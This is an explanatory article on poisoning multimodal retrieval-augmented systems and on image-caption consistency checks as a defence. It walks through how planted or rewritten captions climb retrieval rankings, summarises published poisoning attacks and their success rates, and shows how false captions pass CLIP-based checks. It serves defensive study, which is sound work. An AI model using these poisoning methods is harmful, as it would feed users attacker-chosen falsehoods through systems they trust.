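# Image-caption consistency checks in multimodal retrieval systems, and false captions that pass them

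## How multimodal retrieval works and how false text gets in

A multimodal retrieval system answers questions using a store of images and texts, called a knowledge base. Developers connect this store to a large AI model because the knowledge in the model's parameters, learned in training, has gaps and goes out of date. This technique is called multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, or multimodal RAG. The knowledge base may hold product photographs with descriptions, press pictures with captions, or illustrated encyclopedia pages. Many people can write to such collections, and someone who plants a false description in one may get the system to repeat it. One proposed safeguard, the image-caption consistency check, compares each stored image with its text and flags pairs that do not match. How much this check helps depends on how the system processes an entry between storing it and using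 it in an answer.

### From question to answer

In an example from *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a shopper asks a furniture shop's assistant what colours a certain brand of chair comes in. Each entry in the shop's knowledge base pairs an image with a caption, alt text, tags or a longer description. Researchers often call this text "metadata", but they don't mean camera settings or file headers.

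Before the system receives any questions, it converts its pictures and captions into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. A neural network called an image encoder converts each picture, and a text encoder converts each caption. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, established this approach. Its developers trained the two encoders together on a large body of captioned images so that a picture's embedding would be close to that of its caption. Both kinds of embedding lie in one shared space, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. Some newer encoders use a single network for both images and text. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba model that accepts text, an image or both at once and returns one vector of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model's size.

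The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, with the question at (3, 4) and a caption at (4, 3), the products would sum to 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors would have length 5, and the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96. A caption at (5, 0) would score 15/25 = 0.6, and one at (4, −3), at right angles to the question, would score 0. The similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling a vector doesn't change it.

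The text encoder embeds the shopper's question, and a component called the retriever ranks all entries by their similarity to it and keeps the top few. Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a candidate entry together. In the system of Ha and colleagues, the retriever fetches five entries, and a multimodal language model answers "yes" or "no" when asked if each image is relevant to the question. The system keeps the entries with the highest probability of "yes". Finally, the generator, another multimodal model, writes the answer from the question and the remaining entries.

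Systems differ in whether they rank entries by image, caption or both. Ha and colleagues compare the question with the image alone. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs, one that compares the question with a model-written caption of the image and one that compares it with the image directly. In the paper's experiments, both designs pass only the image to the model that writes the answer, so a false caption could distort the ranking but could not reach that model. Other systems use both image and caption for ranking and answering, and these are the most exposed to false text.

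### How a caption moves an entry up the ranking

A retriever that uses both halves needs a rule for combining them. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, assume a weighted sum:

score = α · sim(query, image) + (1 − α) · sim(query, text)

The weight α ranges from 0, where only the captions affect the ranking, to 1, where only the images do. The table below works through an invented example. Entry A shows the chair the shopper asked about and has a true caption. Entry B shows a different chair, and someone rewrites its caption to echo the shopper's question but doesn't change the photograph.

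| Entry | sim(query, image) | sim(query, text) | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true caption | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| B, original caption | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.280 |
| B, rewritten caption | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.360 |

With equal weights, the new caption raises B's score from well below A's to just above it. The gain is (1 − α) times the change in text similarity, here 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. At α = 0.8, the same edit adds only 0.08, and B stays below A. With these numbers, B overtakes A whenever α is below two thirds.

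An operator who responds by shifting weight from captions to images helps anyone who can tamper with images. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that alters only pixels, which succeeded most often when the image had 60 to 70% of the weight. Lowering the image weight weakened the attack, but the retriever also found the right evidence much less often.

Many systems add the two embeddings and compare the sum with the question, a method that *UniIR* (2023) calls score-level fusion. If the image and text embeddings both have length 1, the cosine similarity of the fused entry equals the weighted score above divided by the length of the fused vector. That length is smaller when image and text point in different directions, so for fixed similarities to the question, a mismatched pair ranks slightly higher than a matching one. Agreement between image and text does not affect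 the plain weighted sum. Neither rule penalises a mismatch, so a defender who wants to catch mismatches has to add a separate check.

### Text tends to outscore images

Text also has an advantage over images even without an attack. In *Chaos in the Text*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) tested retrievers on collections that mix text, images and fused image-text documents. They prepared three versions of each document: the original image, a detailed written description of it, and the image with a short summary. They then tested all three with the same questions. In each of the three models they examined closely, relevant documents scored highest on average as text and lowest as images. When the right document was available only as an image, an irrelevant text outscored it for most questions.

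The same researchers added irrelevant Wikipedia material to image-only collections. Irrelevant images reduced retrieval quality modestly, while an equal number of irrelevant text passages reduced it sharply. They also merged six benchmarks into one mixed collection and measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B fell from an average of 83.5 on the separate image collections to 47.2 on the mixed one, and SigLIP2, a CLIP-style model from Google, fell from 40.9 to 3.8. The larger pool of candidates presumably explains some of that fall, but it cannot explain why text distractors did so much more harm than image distractors.

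Most of these tests used charts, slides and other document images. A year earlier, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, found a similar dip with photographs. In their illustration, a search for "Mountain Fuji" ranks a picture of the mountain below the unrelated sentence "this is a great paper". They attributed this to the modality gap, in which image and text embeddings form separate clusters, and proposed subtracting each cluster's average from its embeddings before comparing them. Sun and colleagues found that this correction reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. They attribute the problem to the model's scoring as well as the geometry of the embeddings. Their training method, Trident, treats all three versions of a document as equally correct answers. It raised a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the mixed collection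 from 40.1 to 73.9.

A scoring bonus common to all text helps false captions only in collections where some entries are images without captions. There, a planted text can outrank the right picture without being especially relevant. If every entry has both an image and a caption, they all receive the bonus, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An attacker's advantage then comes from being free to choose the caption's words.

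### Knowledge poisoning and its two conditions

Knowledge poisoning means planting or altering entries so that a system retrieves them and gives wrong answers. It leaves the models themselves untouched. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, introduced the attack for text-only systems. Their attacker picks a question Q and a wrong answer R, for instance "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and then looks for a text P that satisfies two conditions:

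- Retrieval condition: P is among the k entries most similar to Q, because an entry that stays in the store cannot affect the answer.
- Generation condition: the model answers R when it receives Q with P as its only context.

The retrieval condition is strictly necessary. The generation condition is more of a working assumption that a text which misleads the model on its own will probably still mislead it alongside true texts. The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank very high but won't mislead the model, and a persuasive falsehood may have too little in common with the question to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition.

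Zou and colleagues planted five false texts per targeted question in a collection of 2,681,468 passages built for the Natural Questions benchmark. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions, though the attacker had no access to the retriever or the language model. The planted texts need not contain instructions to the model, so they are harder to spot than prompt injections, whose hidden commands reveal the attack. Zou and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, which suggests that attackers could realistically plant such texts.

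*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extends both conditions to image-text pairs. In one example, a user submits a photograph of the White House and asks which building it shows, and the attacker wants the system to answer "Buckingham Palace". The planted pair must resemble the user's image and question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must then cause the generator to give the attacker's answer.

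An experiment by Ha and colleagues suggests that a false caption can be retrieved without changing the answer. They attached false captions to unaltered images and added these pairs to the store. Their retriever ranks by image alone, so each false pair tied with the true one, and without reranking the system retrieved the false pair for 43.2% of questions. Yet it gave the attacker's answer to only 4.8%. When they put the same captions on blank images, which the system never retrieved, the figure was again 4.8%, so the false captions seem to have changed almost no answers. The generator still received the true photograph, which was probably enough to answer from. Ha and colleagues conclude that poisoning the text alone is not enough. That holds for their design, but Edemacu and Shokri, whose ranking score includes the caption, got far higher success rates by changing only the captions.

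### Who can write to which half

The text-only attacker in Edemacu and Shokri's study cannot alter any image and knows nothing about the retriever or the generator, but can edit the metadata of existing entries or add new ones. In many collections, text is easier to change than images. A marketplace may vet its product pictures while sellers fill in the descriptions. News archives hold professional photographs with captions written by staff or volunteers, and community datasets accept new tags and descriptions from contributors. Edemacu and Shokri also mention large scientific image databases. They present these as plausible settings for an attack and do not document an actual incident.

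Other systems write their own captions, so an attacker has to use the image instead. Liang and colleagues change a small detail in a relevant picture. A captioning model given a picture of a rooster tends to describe the whole bird, so its caption stays harmless. But a question about how many toes the rooster has directs the generator to the altered foot, and the answer is wrong. Ju and colleagues start with pictures unrelated to the question and adjust their pixels until they rank near the top. The system still captions these pictures correctly, but they push useful evidence out of the results. This attack requires full access to the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model. On the same system, an adapted attack that relied on hostile text succeeded only 2.3% of the time, because the system replaced that text with its own.

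An attacker who supplies both the image and the text has the most freedom. A dishonest seller who uploads a whole listing can choose a picture that suits the false description, or generate one, as Ha and colleagues did in their main experiments. Liu and colleagues distinguish "dirty-label" pairs, whose image and text do not match in meaning, from "clean-label" pairs, whose image and text the attacker matches to avoid detection.

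A consistency check seems most likely to work against an attacker who can change only the text. The photograph is genuine and the attacker can't alter it, so a false caption may contradict what it shows.

### How the experiments measure success

Experiments on these attacks measure retrieval of the correct entry and the poisoned entry separately. Recall of the correct entry is the share of questions for which the annotated correct entry appears in the top k results, and the poisoned retrieval rate is the same share for the poisoned entry. Ha and colleagues divide by the number of correct entries instead of the number of questions, which can change the result when a question has two correct entries. Answer accuracy compares the final answer with the reference answer, often by exact match after ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

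Two benchmarks, MultimodalQA and WebQA, recur. Edemacu and Shokri used 230 MultimodalQA questions, each with one correct image-caption pair, and 2,511 WebQA questions, which may have several. They passed the generator one entry per MultimodalQA question and two per WebQA question. A false entry can therefore reach the generator on MultimodalQA only by taking the place of the true one, while on WebQA both can get through and the generator must answer from conflicting evidence.

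On MultimodalQA without any poisoning, CLIP found the right entry for 96.5% of questions, while SigLIP, an earlier version of SigLIP2, found it for only 15.2%. Low recall for SigLIP under attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked.

Attack success rate is the least standardized of these measures, because the studies differ in which questions they count and what they accept as a success.

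| Study | Questions counted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | All targeted questions | The answer is the one the attacker chose |
| Edemacu and Shokri | All poisoned questions | The answer appears word for word in the poisoned caption |
| Ha and colleagues | Questions that two models got wrong without retrieval | The answer matches the attacker's, by exact match or overlap of key entities |
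| Liang and colleagues | Questions with a successfully built poisoned image | The system retrieves that image and the answer agrees in meaning with the attacker's |
| Ju and colleagues | Questions wrong without retrieval and right with a clean store | The system retrieves a poisoned entry and the answer is wrong in any way |

These choices can change the reported results considerably. Edemacu and Shokri report a 50.0% success rate for CLIP with the generator BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA, although the system retrieved the poisoned caption for only 40.4% of questions. The system retrieves a single entry, so a caption that was not retrieved cannot have influenced the answer. Unless the two percentages were calculated on different sets of questions, some of those successes are coincidences in which the model's answer happened to occur in the caption. Ju and colleagues report an average success rate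 of 77.6% for attacks on single questions, while accuracy over all questions fell by 13.2 percentage points in the same experiment. The success rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly with retrieval but not without it, and the drop in accuracy cancelled roughly the whole benefit of having a knowledge base.

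## How a consistency check is built from embedding similarity

A consistency check measures how similar the embeddings of an entry's image and text are, without using the user's question. As Edemacu and Shokri describe it, the premise is that a poisoned caption will match its image less well than a clean one.

For an entry with image I and text t, the consistency score is

s(I, t) = cos(f_img(I), f_text(t))

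where f_img and f_text are the image and text encoders of a model such as CLIP. The operator chooses a threshold τ, and the check then runs as follows:

1. Embed the image and the text.
2. Compute s, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
3. If s is at least τ, accept the entry.
4. If s is below τ, flag the entry, then remove it, lower its rank or send it to a person for review.

Removal is the bluntest response, because a correct entry that falls below the threshold disappears from every future answer. Review avoids that but takes staff time. Demotion lies between the two, and one simple way to write it is

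final score = retrieval score − λ · max(0, τ − s)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the invented furniture example, entry B's rewritten caption raised its retrieval score to 0.525, just above A's 0.500. If B had a consistency score of 0.12, with τ = 0.20 and λ = 0.5, it would lose 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 and fall to 0.485, below A. In practice, a caption about one chair would probably score well above 0.12 on a photograph of another, and B would then keep its place.

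### From dataset cleaning to poisoning defence

Developers first used this check on a large scale to clean training data, not to stop attackers. LAION, a community project, collected images and their alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of that text is spam or boilerplate that has little to do with the picture. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, first dropped very short texts, very small image files and duplicates. They then scored the remaining pairs with CLIP and dropped every pair below 0.3, a value they chose by inspecting examples. (*T-MARS* (2023), a later paper on data filtering, gives the cut-off for the same dataset as 0.281.)

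In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure on about 50 billion pairs. They removed English pairs scoring below 0.28 and, using a multilingual version of CLIP, pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26. This discarded around 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion. They published each surviving pair's score so that others could apply a stricter cut-off. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same filtering step in DataComp, another large image-text collection. Dataset builders can discard this many pairs because the web supplies plenty more, but a retrieval system needs a much lower false rejection rate, since a shop that filtered its listings this heavily would lose most of its catalogue.

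Also in 2021, researchers began to use the same similarity to grade captions. Earlier measures compared a machine-written caption with reference captions that people had written for the same image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed a measure that needs no references:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(caption, image), 0)

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. The score can in principle reach 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out. Hessel and colleagues used the same version of CLIP as LAION, so LAION-5B's English cut-off of 0.28 corresponds to a CLIPScore of about 0.70. The match is not exact because Hessel and colleagues also put "A photo depicts" before each caption.

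Similarity filtering is still common. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most open replications of CLIP train on LAION's filtered pairs or similar open collections. But dataset builders now have many alternatives, and *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Some filters compare the original caption with a model-written caption for the same image. Others use a model trained to judge the quality of a pair, or look for words that don't fit the image.

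Another group of filters compares each image-caption pair with its neighbours. The version in *TraceGuard* finds the ten images most similar to an entry's image and averages the similarity between the entry's caption and the captions of those ten. If similar images usually have captions about dogs and the entry's caption is about insurance, the average will be low. This method compares captions only with other captions, so it avoids some of the problems of comparing text with images, but it needs a collection with enough similar images.

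Researchers who study attacks on retrieval systems have mostly tested the plain version of the check. Ha and colleagues took theirs directly from LAION's filtering step, and Edemacu and Shokri compared the same kind of cosine score for clean and poisoned captions.

### Where the check runs

The check takes the least computation when someone adds an entry, because the system has to embed the entry for retrieval anyway. If it keeps both embeddings, the consistency score takes only one more comparison of two vectors. Even when computing embeddings from scratch, Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card in 2021, a rate at which 100,000 entries take 25 minutes. Checking new entries immediately also lets a person review flagged ones before they affect any answer. The system has to repeat the check after every edit, because an attacker may rewrite existing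 entries. If the operator changes the encoder, the system has to rescore the whole collection.

At ranking time, the system can look up the stored score and apply the penalty from the formula above, which adds one subtraction per candidate. Choosing λ is difficult because a caption that closely matches the question will outweigh the penalty if λ is too small, while useful entries with unusual captions will drop out of the results if it is too large.

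Just before generation, only a handful of entries remain, so the operator can use a slower method, such as asking a multimodal model whether the text describes the image. Checking the current entries also covers any edits made since the last scan. In one configuration, Ha and colleagues' reranker receives the image and caption together, so the operator could use a second prompt to check whether they match, though this would delay every answer.

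Small error rates also add up when an answer draws on several entries. If the check wrongly rejects 0.6% of clean entries and the system retrieves five, about 3% of answers will lose at least one clean entry, assuming that the errors are independent. With a false rejection rate of 5%, about 23% will. If a system passes only one entry to the generator and the check rejects it, the system must fetch a replacement or answer without evidence.

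### Setting the threshold

LAION's developers chose their first cut-off by eye. A more systematic method is to score a sample of entries that the operator trusts and set the threshold at the fifth percentile, so that 5% of them fall below it. Ha and colleagues calibrated their check to a 5% false rejection rate on more than 50,000 benign pairs. The method needs no examples of attacks, and it fixes the false rejection rate in advance if new clean entries resemble the sample. The detection rate still depends on how poisoned entries score.

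A dataset builder can also keep a fixed share of the pairs. One baseline in *T-MARS* keeps the highest-scoring half. That makes sense for choosing training data, but in a retrieval store it would discard half the entries even if all of them were correct.

Whatever the method, the result depends heavily on how rare mismatches are. Suppose consistency scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 for clean entries and 0.12 for mismatched ones, and a standard deviation of 0.04 for both. A threshold of 0.20 is two standard deviations above the mismatched mean and two and a half below the clean mean, so it flags about 97.7% of mismatches and only about 0.6% of clean entries.

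In a collection of 100,000 entries, this check catches about 49 of 50 mismatches. It also flags about 620 clean entries (0.6% of them), so only about one flag in fourteen is a real mismatch. The table shows results for the same collection at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Mismatches caught, of 50 | Clean entries flagged | Share of flags that are mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 35 | 3 | 92% |
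| 0.16 | 42 | 23 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 49 | 620 | 7% |
| 0.234 | 50 | 4,900 | 1% |

The last row approximates the 5% rule. It catches nearly every mismatch in this example, but a reviewer would have to check about 5,000 entries to find 50. An operator who removes flagged entries automatically might prefer 0.16, and one with a review team might accept 0.20. Reviewing the 669 entries flagged at 0.20 would take about eleven hours at a minute each.

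Results on a real collection are likely to be worse than these numbers. A normal distribution has thin tails, whereas a real collection will contain some correct captions that describe little of the picture, and these could score very low. The threshold of 0.20 also flags about 620 entries even when the collection contains no mismatches. Li and colleagues had this problem with TraceGuard, a training-data filter that combines several signals and automatically sets how much to remove. On collections without poison, it removed 5 to 10% of the entries when the data came from a single source and 20% when the sources were mixed.

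### Why a threshold does not carry over to another encoder

A cosine of 0.28 was a sensible cut-off for the version of CLIP that LAION used, but it may be far too strict or too lenient for another encoder. The reason lies in how developers train these models. In CLIP's training, each batch contains N images and their N captions, and the model learns to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. If a_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j, the probability that the model assigns to the right caption is

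P_i = exp(a_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(a_ij / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how sharply the model separates high scores from low ones. Adding the same constant to every cosine multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so P_i doesn't change. The training therefore rewards a gap between right and wrong captions, and the absolute level of the scores makes no difference to this probability.

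The gap between the scores of right and wrong captions can also be small, because CLIP divides scores by a temperature that settles at about 0.01. If the right caption scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.20, the ratio of their softmax terms is e^(0.10/0.01) = e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. Scores of 0.90 and 0.80 would give the same ratio. Once a model is well trained, the loss therefore does little to push the scores of true captions close to 1.

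The level CLIP settles at reflects the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues measured this gap on 5,000 captioned photographs in *Mind the Gap* (2022). CLIP's embeddings have length 1, and the centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart. Within each group the embeddings were bunched together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions.

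These three numbers give a rough estimate of how an unrelated image and caption score. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the two centres equals the average cosine within the images, plus the average cosine within the texts, minus twice the average cosine m between an image and a text:

0.82² ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2m, so m ≈ 0.15

This assumes that all three figures describe the same embeddings. If they do, an image and a random caption score about 0.15 on average, not 0. Two unrelated photographs score 0.47, which is higher than almost any photograph scores with its own caption, since Hessel and colleagues rarely saw image-caption cosines above 0.4. An operator who set the threshold near 1, expecting good matches to score that high, would reject every entry in the store.

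Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang and colleagues trace it partly to the encoders' random starting weights, which put their outputs in separate narrow cones, and training then preserves the separation. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two encoders identical starting weights and training them on differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings overlapped at first but separated as soon as training began at a low temperature, so a gap can form without different starting weights or different kinds of data. Mager and colleagues argue that the training objective itself creates the gap, because pushing all images away from all texts is an easy way to lower the scores of wrong pairs. When they added wrong pairs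 from within the same modality, the gap shrank and retrieval on a standard photo benchmark stayed about as good.

Closing the modality gap in an already trained model is riskier. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts, both of which showed that it could worsen the model's performance. It may also be unnecessary for a consistency check. If the gap shifts all scores by a similar amount, the operator can adjust the threshold to match, as long as the threshold is calibrated on scores from the same encoder.

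In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) measured how much the effect of a fixed threshold can vary between encoders. The study covers only text encoders and uses sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of them with one encoder and 84.5% with another. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The numbers will differ for image-text checks, but the training objective leaves the scale of the similarity scores equally free to vary.

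Tacheny's remedy is calibration, which translates each encoder's cosine into the human rating scale with an increasing function. The simplest of the three functions tested is an S-shaped curve:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here a stretches the encoder's narrow band of scores and b shifts it. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also rated as very similar ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% before calibration and from 78.9% to 85.9% after it, across all encoders and functions. This calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret and transfer, but it can't make an encoder better at telling good pairs from bad ones, because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores. Any threshold on the new scale flags the same pairs as some threshold on the old one. Tacheny also found that the calibrated values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets that people had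 rated under different instructions. A retrieval operator should therefore expect to recalibrate for a new collection as well as for a new encoder.

Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, applied the same type of curve to images with long descriptions, using four encoders that included CLIP and SigLIP. They fitted the curve to matched pairs and similar-looking mismatched ones, then compared the results with 60 people's ratings of how well each description matched its image. The calibrated raw similarity remained closely associated with these ratings. Adding a trained transformation of the embeddings corrected some errors in the scale but weakened both retrieval and the association with the ratings. The human comparison used only 25 image-text pairs, and Gambetti and Han call it exploratory.

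CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the version of SigLIP they tested accepts 64, but the descriptions in their main dataset average about 134 words. If a system cuts off the excess text, a false statement in the last sentences of a product description doesn't affect the consistency score. An operator with long texts needs an encoder with a higher limit, such as JinaCLIP with 8,192 tokens, or has to split the text and score each part. Either change requires a new threshold.

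### What the check catches well

The check works best when an entry's image and text have nothing to do with each other. That happens when someone swaps a product photograph for an unrelated one or pastes the same advertisement under hundreds of pictures. It also happens by accident, such as when a faulty import script shifts every caption down by one row. The check should also easily catch careless attacks, such as the false captions that Ha and colleagues put on blank images, since a blank image supports no description.

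Hessel and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested CLIPScore on a benchmark that has two captions for each photograph. In one part of the benchmark, people wrote both captions, but one was wrong. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that people preferred in 99.3% of these cases. This task is easier than a consistency check because CLIPScore only had to choose the better of two captions for the same image. A check has to judge a single caption against a fixed threshold, even though scores also vary from one picture to the next.

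Li and colleagues tested a CLIPScore filter on training data poisoned in 19 attack set-ups. The filter removed about 4.6% of clean pairs on average. In six set-ups it caught 94 to 100% of the poisoned pairs, including every one from an early attack that teaches a model to associate chosen images with the wrong label. In the other thirteen it caught at most 26%, and none from two attacks that keep each image plausibly matched to its text. The filter caught 98% of the poisoned pairs from an attack called BadCLIP, but in a separate experiment in the same paper, CLIP similarity detected only 2% of BadCLIP pairs at a false rejection rate of 5%. The result may depend on how the researchers configured the attack. These attacks also aim to change what a model learns, whereas a poisoned retrieval entry has to mislead a model that is already trained.

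The check is much less reliable when correct captions include information that a picture can't show. Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on pairs of machine-written captions for *New York Times* photographs. It gave the higher score to the caption people preferred only 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. METEOR, an older measure that compares a caption with a reference text, reached 93%. For one photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to a caption that called it a dining room. People preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York, which had included the home in a tour, though nothing visible in the room could have confirmed that.

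## Consistency, relevance and truth are different properties

A consistency check measures one of three properties that a retrieval system needs its entries to have:

- **Consistency**: the text fits the image, so that someone who saw only the picture could accept the text as its caption.
- **Relevance**: the entry helps to answer the user's question.
- **Truth**: what the text asserts is the case.

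The consistency score estimates consistency and the retriever's score estimates relevance, but neither measures whether the text is true. Suppose a shop sells an armchair called the Alder in green, grey and blue, and a customer asks what colours it comes in.

| Image | Text | Consistent | Relevant | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Alder armchair | "The Alder armchair, also available in grey and blue" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
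| Green Alder armchair | "The Alder armchair, also available in red" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Green sofa | "A green three-seat sofa" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The shop's front door | "The Alder armchair comes in green, grey and blue" | No | Yes | Yes |

Even a perfect consistency check would flag only the entry with the front door, although its text answers the customer correctly. It would accept the false claim about red, because a photograph of a green chair can't show which other colours the shop sells.

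### The argument behind the check

Edemacu and Shokri describe the defence's premise as a single expectation, that poisoned text will match its image less well than clean text. It is easier to test when broken into steps:

1. Poisoned text is false.
2. False text fits its image less well than true text does.
3. A poor fit lowers the consistency score.
4. Therefore, a low score reveals poisoned text.

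The conclusion would not follow even if the three premises always held. Every poisoned entry would then score low, so an operator could trust the entries that score high. But a low score would be a sign of poison only if true captions rarely scored low. In practice, the premises and this added condition are tendencies at best. Exceptions to the premises let poisoned entries through, and true captions with low scores cause false alarms.

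### What could expose a false caption

Whether a false caption fits its image badly depends on what the caption gets wrong. Some false captions misdescribe a visible detail. In an example from Edemacu and Shokri, a user asks what style of earrings the Indian singer P. Susheela is wearing, and a planted caption claims that they are studs. No other caption in the store mentions her earrings. The retriever fetches the planted caption and the generator repeats the claim, although anyone who looked closely at the photograph could see that it is false. The second premise therefore holds here, but the third may not, since an encoder that condenses a whole portrait into one vector may retain little information about an earring.

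The generator made the error even though it had the photograph. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) describes the same weakness in vision-language models. When misleading text contradicted the picture, the models failed on questions they could otherwise answer. In that study, the false text came with the question rather than from a knowledge base.

Other captions are false about something the image doesn't show, such as a price, a date or the designer's name. *MMMMM* (2026), a taxonomy of misleading posts with images, gives the example of an ordinary headshot of a politician attached to a false claim. The photo does show that politician, and the post would be just as deceptive without it. A better encoder would not help, because the image contains no evidence against the claim. Ju and colleagues counted 801 questions about such facts among the 1,000 in their main test, including when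 a building was constructed and who made an artwork. Their questions came from InfoSeek, a benchmark that focuses on knowledge that a picture alone doesn't supply, so the share would probably be lower in a furniture shop.

Which facts an encoder can recognise in an image depends partly on what it has learned. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIP confidently recognised Muhammad Ali boxing, and that it tended to match black-and-white photographs with older dates, in one case choosing 1933 over 1977. A false name in a caption may therefore lower the score if the face is famous, but probably won't if the face is unknown.

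A third kind of false caption ties a genuine photograph to the wrong event. Ni (2026) constructed an example in *SAFE-MR* from a real aerial picture of a flood. The caption presents it as a 2025 flood in "City A", but the picture shows Mabi, a district of Kurashiki in Japan, in July 2018. The caption fits the picture because both depict a flood, so only a record of where the picture came from can expose the error. Unlike the politician's headshot, such a picture helps mislead readers. In another example from *MMMMM*, a post claims that a rally drew a large crowd, and its only visible support is a photograph of a crowd at a music festival.

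### Genuine photographs of the wrong event

Researchers call authentic photographs with false captions out-of-context images. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), they are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. They cost almost nothing to produce, and the photograph makes the claim beside it look more credible. *MiD-VLM* (2026) notes that the image and the caption may each be plausible alone, so a detector has to consider how they relate.

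In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) built a large dataset of mismatched photographs and captions from the archives of four news organisations. They first tried random mismatches, but these were too easy to detect. Given a caption, CLIP picked the right photograph over four random ones 97% of the time. They therefore searched for wrong photographs that would look convincing, such as the same person on another occasion or the same type of scene at another event. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, their methods returned photographs of a flood in New York, the president of a Japanese company and a ruined highway in Chile.

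They then discarded weak matches until, for half of the captions, CLIP scored the wrong photograph at least as high as the right one. CLIP's accuracy at choosing between the two was therefore 50% by design and doesn't measure how well CLIP would do on ordinary news. But the full dataset has about 1.3 million pairs, including some duplicates, and half of them are false, so wrong photographs that score as well as the right one are evidently not hard to find in a large archive.

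People also accepted most of the false pairs. Luo and colleagues showed each of 200 pairs to five people, told them not to use a search engine, and asked whether the image could belong to the caption. The participants judged 96% of the true pairs correctly but only 35% of the false ones. Many of these false captions therefore fit their photographs by everyday standards, and the second premise fails for human judges as well as for encoders.

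Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, tested a small classifier that used only the similarity between image and text. It reached 80.7% accuracy on a balanced subset of NewsCLIPpings. They used a larger version of CLIP than the one used to filter the dataset, which probably explains much of this success, because a pair selected to score well with one encoder may not score well with another.

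They also tested the classifier on VERITE, a benchmark of 1,000 annotated real-world pairs. Its "out-of-context" pairs combine a truthful text with a picture from a different context. In its "miscaptioned" pairs, the image and text are closely related, but the text misstates something important, such as the person, date or event. Ni's flood picture would belong to the second group. For the results below, the classifier also used similarities to images and texts found on the web.

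| Pairs in VERITE | Median image-text similarity | Share the classifier judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.31 | 89.9% |
| Out of context | 0.24 | 70.8% |
| Miscaptioned | 0.29 | 12.4% |

The classifier flagged 12.4% of the miscaptioned pairs and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the true ones, so it did little better than flagging pairs at random. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that it relied on surface similarity rather than assessing facts. The medians suggest that a simple threshold would also work poorly. With this encoder, a threshold of 0.20 would accept more than half of both kinds of false pair. A threshold of 0.29 would reject half of the miscaptioned pairs, but the median true pair scores only 0.02 higher, so many true pairs would probably be rejected too.

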